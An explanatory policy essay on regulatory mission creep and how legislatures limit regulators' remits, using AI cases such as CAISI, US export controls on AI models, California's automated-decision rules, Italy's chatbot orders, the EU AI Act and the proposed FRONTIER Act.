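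A regulator can also leave the public unprotected by defining its mission too narrowly. Before the mortgage crisis, federal banking agencies saw their job as keeping banks sound and did not regard protecting borrowers as part of it. Accusations of mission creep can give an agency an excuse to neglect some of its duties.

Bernstein and Rodríguez, in *Working with Statutes*, go further in defending officials' judgement. From 39 interviews with career staff and political appointees at eleven federal agencies, they concluded that officials act as custodians of their statutes. Officials begin with the text, consider the agency's long-term mission, and consult Congress, the president, the courts and the people affected. On this view, a law continues to have an effect after the coalition that passed it has gone only because officials adapt it to new facts.

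The interviews are good evidence of how officials understand their work, but weaker evidence that they stay within the law, because an official who had stretched a statute would probably also describe the decision as faithful to the statute's purpose. Still, a legislature that writes "unfair practices" instead of listing them presumably expects someone to apply the phrase to practices it hasn't thought of, though it is harder to say how far that expectation goes.

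### Three tests

An outsider can examine a regulator's new activity by asking about its purpose, its authorisation and its effect on the regulator's original work.

**Does the activity serve the statute's purpose?** The answer should come from the statute's text, structure and history, since almost anything can serve a purpose as vague as "public welfare". Gellhorn and Verkuil suggest looking at how far the activity is from the agency's usual work, how important the question is, and whether another agency already has the job. All three factors counted against the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to restrict cigarette marketing in the 1990s. The agency had previously accepted that it had no such power unless a seller made health claims. Tobacco was also a major industry, and Congress had given other agencies the task of enforcing its tobacco laws.

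A legislature's vote on a regulator's new activity is the best evidence that the activity is authorised. Funding in a budget is weaker evidence, because legislators may approve a large spending bill without noticing one line. An executive order shows what the president wants, but the agency still needs a statute that authorises the activity.

**Did the original task suffer?** Lee draws on the legal scholar Eric Biber's distinction between tasks that help each other and tasks that compete. A privacy regulator that learns how chatbots collect data may get better at its old work. If it also had to judge whether chatbots give sound medical advice, it would need different experts and might have to take the money for them from privacy inspections. Fewer inspections, longer delays and missing reports are all signs that the tasks are competing.

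An activity is mission creep if it goes beyond the statute's purpose and the legislature hasn't separately approved it. Damage to the agency's original task shows how much harm the growth is doing, but not whether it is mission creep, because a legislature can lawfully give an agency more work than it can handle.

A legislature can approve a wider remit after an agency has already claimed it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the Food and Drug Administration had no authority to regulate tobacco, and Congress gave it that authority in 2009. Congress also repealed the main barriers between commercial and investment banking in late 1999. These votes changed what the agencies could do from then on, but they aren't evidence that the agencies had been entitled to act earlier.

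The tests give these results for several AI cases:

| Activity | Within the statute's purpose? | Who authorised it? | Mission creep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's voluntary tests of AI models | Yes | The executive, using a power Congress gave CAISI's parent agency | No |
| CAISI's work against foreign regulation | Doubtful | The Commerce Secretary | Probably, though minor |
| US export controls that took AI models off the market | Partly | The executive, under export law | Possibly |
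| California's rules on automated decisions | Yes, as adopted | Voters, in 2020 | No |
| Italy's data protection orders against chatbots | Mostly | EU legislators, in general terms | No, except at the edges |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI models | Yes | EU legislators, specifically | No |

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US body that tests AI models has never had a statute of its own. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order directing NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department, to develop guidelines for testing AI. Two days later, the administration announced that NIST would house a new AI Safety Institute.

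Paul Winfree, an official in the first Trump administration, argued in *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (National Review) that Congress had neither created nor funded the US AI Safety Institute. He objected to the institute's use of $10 million from a fund for modernising government technology. Large AI companies were campaigning to give the institute a permanent legal basis, which he saw as an attempt to choose their own regulator.

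The official documents support only part of this. Biden's order does not mention the institute, so Winfree is wrong that the order established it, though that arguably makes its origins even more informal. But Congress passed a law at the start of 2021 directing NIST to support research on measuring AI systems and to develop voluntary standards for them. Testing a model with its developer's consent fits that purpose well. The statement accompanying Congress's spending law of March 2024 also set aside up to $10 million for the institute. Calling it an unlawful regulator is therefore an exaggeration, especially as it couldn't make rules or compel companies to do anything.

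In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new priorities were to concentrate on national-security risks, assess foreign models, and help guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The last task is hard to describe as measurement. The Commerce Department already promoted trade, so the task was not new to the department, but giving it to CAISI may make foreign governments doubt that the center's test results are neutral.

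The testing agreements of May 2026 are closer to the original purpose. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) records that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate models before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. MeriTalk reports that CAISI also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Because these are contracts, their terms can change without a vote or public consultation. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed its description of the new agreements from its website, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

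The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of the work on frontier models, rather than CAISI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected that assessments under the order might build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

CAISI's original work then suffered. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, protested in the U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026) that these assessments had helped researchers and businesses, for example by revealing security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, complained that CAISI was no longer publishing results on how Chinese models manipulate their answers.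 Some findings still came out, since Khanna's letter quotes one from a July evaluation that CAISI carried out with its British counterpart. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft testing guidance. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.

CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the White House removed one director after four days in April and that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST took over temporarily. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, found that the centre still had no permanent director and had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

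Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three of CAISI's senior officials would move there. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters of the change hope it will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear politicians will alter or suppress its findings. Both could happen, but outsiders could easily see only the added influence and money.

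CAISI's history is therefore mostly the reverse of mission creep. Its formal duties changed little after 2025, but officials moved authority elsewhere and cut back its public reporting without a decision by Congress. As with mission creep, the public can't hold legislators responsible for a change they didn't make.

A statute would make such changes harder. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would write CAISI's existing duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, according to Transformer. FedScoop reports that Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment raising the figure to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Some legislators want to move CAISI out of the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. Lee's analysis partly supports this, since agencies tend to neglect duties that conflict with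 their main one.

A small budget also limits CAISI's work on its original task. The Associated Press puts the budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much. The ratios differ because the Associated Press counts only the $10 million a year that Congress provides, while Transformer's figure of about $15 million includes half of a two-year loan from the technology fund.

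### Export controls as a release decision

The government's use of export controls in June 2026 is a better candidate for mission creep. The controls effectively took Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable off the market for a time. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department formally made the decision after a struggle among presidential advisers, and that CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence.

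Export law lets the government keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, and that plausibly includes a model that is good at breaking into computers. The government can also argue that it had to act within days, before Congress could have passed a law. But American customers lost access too. That was a side effect of a lawful purpose if officials wanted to stop foreigners from using the models and had no narrower way to do it. But if they wanted to decide whether the models were safe enough for Americans, they used an export law to create a domestic licensing system that Congress had not approved.

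The public can't tell which account is right because the government hasn't explained its standards. In August the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked for the public process and standards that the administration uses to limit access to models, and offered to work with the administration on a lasting framework. The controls also affect the testing programme. In the title of its commentary, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the June order "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications". A developer that has seen a competitor lose its market may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

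### California's rules on automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency has a much clearer mandate than CAISI. Voters created it in November 2020 by approving Proposition 24, which required it to write rules on people's rights to learn about businesses' automated decisions and to opt out of them. The measure also required the agency to make businesses carry out risk assessments and yearly cybersecurity audits if their use of personal data poses a significant risk.

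The dispute was about how far those instructions went. The agency's 2024 draft covered software that merely helped a person decide, some targeted advertising, and the use of personal data to train AI. Business groups said the agency was turning a privacy law into a general AI law. In early 2025 a group of state legislators told the agency that it had no authority to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom warned about the cost. Alastair Mactaggart, who had led the campaign for Proposition 24 and sat on the agency's board, had already voted against starting the formal process because he thought the draft went too far.

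The agency's defenders reasonably replied that Proposition 24 expressly includes "profiling", which it defines as automated processing that evaluates personal characteristics, including someone's interests and behaviour. Targeted advertising often does this. The text also doesn't limit automated decisions to those made without human involvement.

In 2025 the agency cut the advertising provisions, removed references to AI, and limited the rules on automated decisions to technology that fully or substantially replaces human judgement in important matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply with those rules. Privacy and labour groups objected that an employer could now avoid the rules by having a manager glance at the software's recommendation. New York City's hiring law has a similar weakness.

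The final rules are within the agency's purpose and have unusually direct public approval. The draft was closer to the limit of that purpose, especially on training AI, but it was not all mission creep, given the text that voters approved. The agency doesn't seem to have neglected its original task, since it fined Honda and the retailer Tractor Supply for ordinary privacy violations in the same year. The dispute also took place in public. Critics could read each draft, and the agency had to respond to their comments before the rules took effect.

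### Italy's orders against chatbots

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data through ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after expanding its privacy notice, letting people object to the use of their data for training, and asking users to confirm their age. In December 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

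The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, was applying existing law to OpenAI, although critics saw a privacy office deciding whether a whole country could use a new technology. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to personal data whatever technology processes it. The Garante asked whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on people's data, whether it had told them, and whether it corrected false statements about them. These are ordinary data protection questions, and legislators gave the authority the power to stop unlawful processing, so the size of the effect doesn't make the action mission creep.

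The Garante's concern about children is less clearly within its remit. It complained that without an age check, ChatGPT could give children answers unsuitable for their development. Almost two months earlier, it had made a similar argument against Replika, a companion chatbot that it said could also harm emotionally fragile users. The GDPR gives children's data special protection, so checking ages before collecting their data is easy to justify, but judging whether a chatbot's answers are good for a thirteen-year-old is closer to regulating content. The Garante's defenders can reply that a chatbot that gets a lonely child to share secrets raises both data protection and content problems, and that no other authority was ready to act.

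Italy's parliament has since given the main supervisory jobs under the EU's AI Act to the country's digital and cybersecurity agencies, and left the Garante's data protection powers in place. This weakens any future claim that the Garante must fill a regulatory gap. If the Garante began ordering changes to chatbots' tone or emotional effects for reasons other than data protection, it would be doing work that parliament had given to those agencies.

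### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI mainly by use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Member states' governments added provisions on general-purpose AI to their version in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, and the European Parliament added its own in June 2023. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the models themselves, partly to protect European developers. The negotiators settled on binding rules in December, and Parliament and the member states approved the final law in 2024.

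Opponents fairly objected that a law designed around risky uses now also regulated a technology that might have thousands of uses, and that legislators had added the rules late and under pressure. But the remit grew inside the legislature, where the objectors could argue and vote. Among the AI cases, this is the clearest example of growth that does not meet the definition of mission creep, whether the rules are good or bad.

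The Commission's remit could still grow through the way it applies the AI Act. It can change the computing threshold above which the act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, although Parliament or the member states can block the change. Growth through the voluntary code of practice is harder to prevent. The act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, but mentions independent external testing only in an explanatory recital, as one option. The code's safety chapter generally expects outside evaluators. When Meta declined to sign the code, it said the code contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". That overstates the gap on outside testing, because the recital mentions it and companies may show compliance in other ways. But if the Commission came to treat the code as the only convincing evidence of compliance, outside evaluation would become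 a duty without another vote.

### How audits can widen a remit

Private auditing can turn a question into a rule in much the same way. Suppose an auditor asks the hypothetical developer Larkfield whether a board member is responsible for AI safety. The law doesn't require this, but Larkfield expects a better report if it can say yes, so it appoints one. Other developers do the same. Within a few years the auditor treats companies without such a board member as deficient, and an official who inspects the auditor's files asks why it used to accept them. The new requirement might be sensible, but no one proposed it publicly, and courts can't easily review it.

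Auditors have reasons to add checks and few reasons to remove them. They get the blame if they leave out something that later causes a disaster, while the client pays for any unnecessary check. They also earn more from a larger audit. An auditor that charges $2,000 for each of 200 checks earns $400,000. If it adds ten checks a year and drops none, its fee reaches $500,000 after five years, even though the law hasn't changed.

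The audits that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 are the best-known example of such growth. One short section of the act required managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, such as the rule that one person can't both approve and make a payment. Each company's auditor had to attest to that assessment.

In 2004 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board issued a standard that required the auditor to give two opinions, one on the managers' assessment and one on the controls themselves. The board could cite a different section of the act, which required it to make auditors test controls and report their findings. But auditors, who now faced inspections by the same board, went much further than many people had expected. They documented and tested minor controls whose failure was unlikely to cause a serious error in the accounts.

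The SEC had estimated that compliance would cost an average company about $91,000 a year, excluding the auditor's fee. Financial Executives International, a professional association, surveyed 217 mostly large companies and found an average first-year cost of about $4.4 million, including auditors' fees. The fees and the size of the companies mean the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the SEC's estimate was clearly far too low.

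Regulators and legislators then cut the work back. In 2005 the SEC and the board told auditors to use more judgement and fewer checklists. A new standard in 2007 dropped the separate opinion on the managers' assessment and told auditors to concentrate on the greatest risks. An SEC survey found that companies' average yearly cost fell afterwards from $2.87 million to $2.33 million, about 19%. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller listed companies from the auditor's part of the work.

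Much of the growth served the act's purpose, and Congress had asked for audits of controls, so "mission creep" isn't quite the right name for it. The growth also brought benefits: in 2013 the Government Accountability Office found that exempt companies had to correct their published accounts more often than companies whose auditors checked their controls, though the exempt companies were smaller and may have had weaker accounts for other reasons. But auditors determined much of what the law cost and required in practice through the detailed tests they chose.

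The same could happen if the FRONTIER Act became law, because private assessors would need the Under Secretary of Commerce to approve their plans. An Under Secretary who cared about political bias in chatbots could let applicants know that plans covering it were more likely to be approved, even though the bill concerns catastrophic risk. An assessor that needed a licence would have little reason to object, and its clients would have to pay for the extra work.

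### How audits can restrain a remit

Fixed audit criteria can also keep a regulator within its remit. The Illinois act limits its audit to a particular section, so an auditor who began to report on discrimination would be going beyond the job the legislature defined. New York City's hiring audit is narrower still, because the auditor mostly calculates prescribed ratios and has little opportunity to invent requirements. But neither audit catches harms outside its criteria. A legislature that wants auditors to use judgement has to accept some risk that they will widen the scope of their own work.

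An extension of a regulator's remit is easier to spot when the audit criteria are written down, because anyone can compare this year's list with last year's. In an ordinary inspection, an official may ask anything and leave no public record. Auditors could make the comparison more useful by citing the legal provision behind each question that has one and labelling the rest as advice. Larkfield could then decline to appoint a safety director without its auditor calling that a breach. If the regulator wanted to make the appointment compulsory, it would have to propose a rule in public or ask the legislature for the power to require it.

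Charging companies for audits can also restrain the growth of a regulator's remit. Taxpayers rarely notice the cost of a regulator's additional questions, but companies notice an invoice, and their complaints helped bring about the changes of 2007 and 2010. This pressure works best against expensive and useless checks, but it may also remove valuable ones, since an audited company has as much reason to complain about a question that exposes a serious fault as about one that wastes its time.

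## Setting limits on a regulator's remit

Companies that object to their audit bills can restrain a regulator, but only on matters that cost them money. A legislature that wants firmer limits has to write them into the law. Each limit also prevents the regulator from doing some useful work, and legislators have to guess years in advance whether the limit will do more good than harm.

### Purpose and harm

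A purpose clause states what a law is for, so courts and critics can cite it when an agency departs from that purpose. It rarely decides a dispute by itself because most purposes are broad. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has no purpose clause. Its long title refers to "Federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier artificial intelligence", which could justify almost any rule about a large model.

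The bill's definition of harm is a much stronger limit. Like Illinois's, it covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. An official who wanted to regulate chatbots' political bias or bad medical advice would find little support in that wording. *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for letting the Commerce Department intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

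The drawback is that harm spread over many incidents may not count. If a model defrauded two million people of $600 each over a year, the total would be $1.2 billion, but a court that treated each theft as a separate incident would find no catastrophe. The bill also doesn't count falls in share prices as property damage, so a model that crashed the stock market might have caused no damage as the bill defines it.

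Legislators can reduce this drawback by defining harm differently for different powers. Under the federal bill, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt, but the government can suspend a model only if a catastrophe is imminent. The Illinois act requires developers to report those events only if they cause death or injury. The federal approach seems better, since an unnecessary report burdens a developer far less than an unnecessary shutdown does. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control". *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, interprets the phrase as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, and asks the sponsors to confirm this so that a later official can't interpret it differently.

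### Thresholds that can only rise

Computing and revenue thresholds exclude small companies and universities from a regulator's remit. A developer can estimate its computing before training starts, and an official can't easily dispute the figure. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that computing is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for risk. As algorithms improve, models below a fixed threshold can be just as capable as the ones it was meant to cover.

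Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official must consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Cheaper hardware can be a reason to raise the computing threshold, because more harmless models will cross it, but better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower it. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted, but the bill doesn't require anyone to consider a decrease.

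Suppose the hypothetical developer Larkfield trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold. Better algorithms then let a rival build an equally capable model with one-tenth of the computing:

2 × 10^26 ÷ 10 = 2 × 10^25

This is a fifth of the threshold, so a rival that has trained nothing larger doesn't have to report incidents or be audited. The government couldn't suspend the rival's model even in an emergency, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a *frontier* model. If Larkfield switched to the cheaper method, it would still be a frontier developer, because it "has trained" a frontier model, but most of its duties wouldn't apply to the new model. The Illinois act uses the present tense, "trains", so that law might not cover Larkfield at all once it stopped training larger models.

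If the computing needed for a given ability fell threefold every year, the tenfold saving would take about two years, and a model as capable as Larkfield's would fall below the threshold in less than eight months. The threefold rate is only an illustration, but JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) notes that frontier labs have already trained sophisticated models with less computing than earlier ones. The leading companies will probably use such savings to build more capable models, which would keep them above the threshold. Companies whose models fall below it are more likely to be followers, which may have weaker safeguards.

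It is unclear whether states could fill the gap. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the bill's ban on new state obligations. That ban refers to any "AI model", but it concerns catastrophic risk, which the bill defines in terms of frontier models. A court could therefore rule either way on whether states may regulate the rival's model.

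The one-way rule prevents a form of mission creep. Without it, an official could lower the threshold at will and extend the law to hundreds of start-ups without a vote in Congress. But the rule also lets the remit shrink without a vote, since no legislator would have decided to exempt the rival.

| Law | Computing threshold | Who can change it | Does it cover an equally capable model trained with less? |
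|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act bill | 10^26 | The Under Secretary, upwards only | No |
| Illinois act | 10^26 | The legislature | No |
| California's SB 1047, May 2024 version | 10^26, or performance similar to a 10^26 model of 2024 | The legislature | Yes |
| California's SB 1047, final version | 10^26 and a training cost above $100 million | A state agency, for the computing figure, from 2027 | Only if the agency lowered the figure and the model still cost enough |
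| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Yes, the Commission can designate a model for its capabilities |

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody has tested either version. The EU's combination looks the most durable, although judging capability is slower and easier to dispute than counting operations. *Congress moves at tech pace* proposes reversing the American rule so that the Under Secretary could lower the computing threshold but not raise it. That would fix the problem with the rival, but the law would cover more and more harmless models as hardware became cheaper.

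Congress can't simply copy the EU's veto, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Congress could instead let the Under Secretary lower the threshold, but not below a fixed floor such as 10^25, and make each reduction lapse after two years unless Congress confirmed it.

The FRONTIER Act's audit duty has a gap because it depends on revenue as well as spending. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing would have to report incidents but not hire an auditor.

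### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces legislators to review a regulator and vote on whether to keep it. It also lets a small group end a useful programme by blocking the vote. In July 2023 the US federal programme for securing high-risk chemical plants lapsed after one senator objected to a quick renewal, and its inspectors lost their legal powers.

The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, but its emergency orders expire. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary of Commerce can renew a final order only after making a new finding based on the current facts. Putting expiry dates on these orders is probably better than putting one on the whole Act, because the regulator has to keep justifying its most intrusive power while its routine work continues.

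The bill's ban on state laws has no expiry date either, unlike the three-year ban in the June draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that if a court struck down the federal disclosure duties, the ban on state laws could survive without them. An expiry date would at least let the states act again if Congress did nothing.

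### Budgets and fees

A regulator's budget is a powerful but crude limit, because a regulator can't do much that it can't pay for. Apart from registration fees, the Under Secretary's office would depend on annual funding from Congress, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't authorise. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* contrasts this with the June draft, which authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts. If the money came late, the office would have to write its main regulations within 180 days while still looking for staff.

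Illinois recovers the cost of administering its entire act from large developers. Levi and colleagues confirm that the enacted law divides this cost among the developers pro rata. The Illinois General Assembly's earlier engrossed text bases each year's fees on the agency's cost estimate and adds any deficit from previous years. If the agency expected to spend $3 million and six developers paid equal shares, each would owe $500,000. If it spent $3.6 million, each would owe another $100,000 later. The clause doesn't specify whether shares are equal or depend on revenue.

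Charging developers fees protects the Illinois agency from having duties it has no money to carry out, and spares taxpayers the expense. The danger is that the agency estimates its own costs, with no cap, and can pass any overspending on to companies. The state legislature normally still has to approve the spending, which is an important check. A legislature could also set a maximum fee and let that maximum rise with the number of developers, so that the agency could handle more companies but would have to ask the legislature before taking on new subjects.

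A cap on a regulator's budget also gives politicians a way to weaken it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a limit set by law. In 2025 Congress cut that limit by almost half without changing the bureau's duties.

### Reports to the legislature

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have three days to send congressional committees a copy of any emergency order and the reasons for it, and would have to report twice a year on the use of this power. Committees could then object while an order was still in force. The bill requires much less reporting on routine supervision. The Under Secretary's yearly report covers safety incidents but needn't mention how many redactions the office rejected or how many repeat assessments it ordered, so Congress might never find out if the office had done neither.

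In Illinois, the yearly report due from 2029 can recommend changes to the act. The act's thresholds are fixed, so the report is the main official way to tell legislators that a threshold no longer works. Such reports take few resources to produce, but legislators can ignore them.

### How American courts police remits

Two Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to extend their remits. The first, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), concerned a clause in the Clean Air Act that let the Environmental Protection Agency base emission limits on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had decided that the best system included moving electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The court held, by six votes to three, that a decision of such economic and political importance needed clear authorisation from Congress, a requirement known as the *major questions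 doctrine*.

The court had already used similar reasoning in 2021 to end a public health agency's ban on evictions, which covered about 17 million tenants. In *The Major Questions Doctrine and the Administrative State*, Boykin supports limiting agencies but calls the doctrine a "patchwork" because nobody can define what counts as major. An agency therefore can't be sure in advance whether a new rule needs clearer authority.

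*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) arose from a federal agency's attempt to make herring boats carry observers and pay for them. The statute let the agency require observers but expressly made boats pay for them only in certain other fisheries. Under a 1984 precedent called *Chevron*, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges can still consider an agency's opinion, and Congress can still give an agency discretion by statute. In 1999, Gellhorn and Verkuil had asked for a narrower change, an end to deference on questions about the limits of an agency's jurisdiction.

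The fishermen's argument could easily recur in AI auditing. If the Under Secretary wanted developers to pay into a common fund for auditors, a developer could argue that Congress had ruled out any other levy by expressly allowing only registration fees in the FRONTIER Act. Legislators who want pooled payment should write it into the law.

Courts don't appear to have applied either doctrine to safety rules for frontier models, largely because no federal agency has issued any. The closest AI example is the Federal Communications Commission's 2024 decision that a 1991 law restricting calls with an "artificial" voice covers AI-generated voices. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), a case about faxes, the Supreme Court applied *Loper Bright* and held that trial courts don't have to follow the commission's reading of that law. The commission's view of AI voices will probably survive,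 because a cloned voice is artificial in the ordinary sense.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer couldn't challenge a provisional emergency order in court until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. It could get a hearing within the Commerce Department, which would have to justify the order with adequate evidence. This would let the government act faster than a lawsuit would allow, but for up to 45 days the department would be judging its own decision.

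The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June 2026, Anthropic could have challenged the export controls on its models under this clause. Officials could have replied that they were worried about foreign access, which might have put the controls outside the clause.

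EU courts apply a similar rule. Legislators can leave details to the Commission but must settle the "essential elements" of a law themselves. In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled rules on patrolling the EU's sea borders because they contained political choices that belonged to the legislature. The AI Act expressly lets the Commission change the computing threshold, so a reasonable change should hold up in court. A Commission measure that made outside evaluators compulsory for every large model would be much easier to challenge.

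### Harms outside the remit

Strict limits can leave regulators unable to respond to a danger they have noticed. In 1998 the head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission suggested regulating privately traded derivatives, and other financial officials objected. Two years later Congress barred both the agency and the Securities and Exchange Commission from regulating most of that market. In 2008 the insurer AIG nearly collapsed, largely because of such derivatives, and the government committed up to $182 billion to rescue it. Congress gave regulators authority over the market in 2010.

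The frontier AI laws could create a similar gap. They cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a model trained solely on virus genomes would fall outside them however dangerous it was. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

### Powers that nobody uses

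A regulator can also have enough authority but not use it. In 1994 Congress gave the Federal Reserve power to prohibit unfair and deceptive mortgage lending. The Fed did not issue broad rules under that power until July 2008, after the housing market had collapsed. New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law is a smaller example.

Courts are much less help when a regulator fails to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce. Courts can still order an agency to do something specific that a statute requires, such as issuing a rule by a deadline. A statute that says an agency "shall" act by a certain date therefore protects the public more than one that lists many things the agency "may" do.

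The FRONTIER Act has such deadlines for its main regulations, but nothing obliges the Secretary to act on a report of imminent danger. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the Under Secretary would have no general power to demand documents after an incident and would depend on what the developer chose to disclose. Congress could leave the decision to act with the Secretary but require a response to each auditor's warning within a few days, either an order or written reasons for not issuing one.

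A government can dissolve an agency that was not created by statute before the agency uses its powers. The same commentary describes the Cyber Safety Review Board, which an executive order created to investigate major computer break-ins. In January 2025 the government dissolved it by memo while it was investigating an attack on American telephone companies. Congress could have prevented this by writing the board into law.

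### Questions for judging a draft law

- Which serious harms would the regulator have to ignore, and does anyone else have the power to deal with them?
- Would the law still cover today's most dangerous model if someone rebuilt it with a tenth of the computing?
- Who can widen or narrow the law's coverage, and does the legislature have to approve the change?
- If the legislature does nothing for five years, which powers lapse and which continue?
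- Does the regulator have money for all of its duties, and who can stop it from spending more?
- Must it report the powers it didn't use as well as the ones it did?
- Can anyone go to court when the regulator does too little, or only when it does too much?
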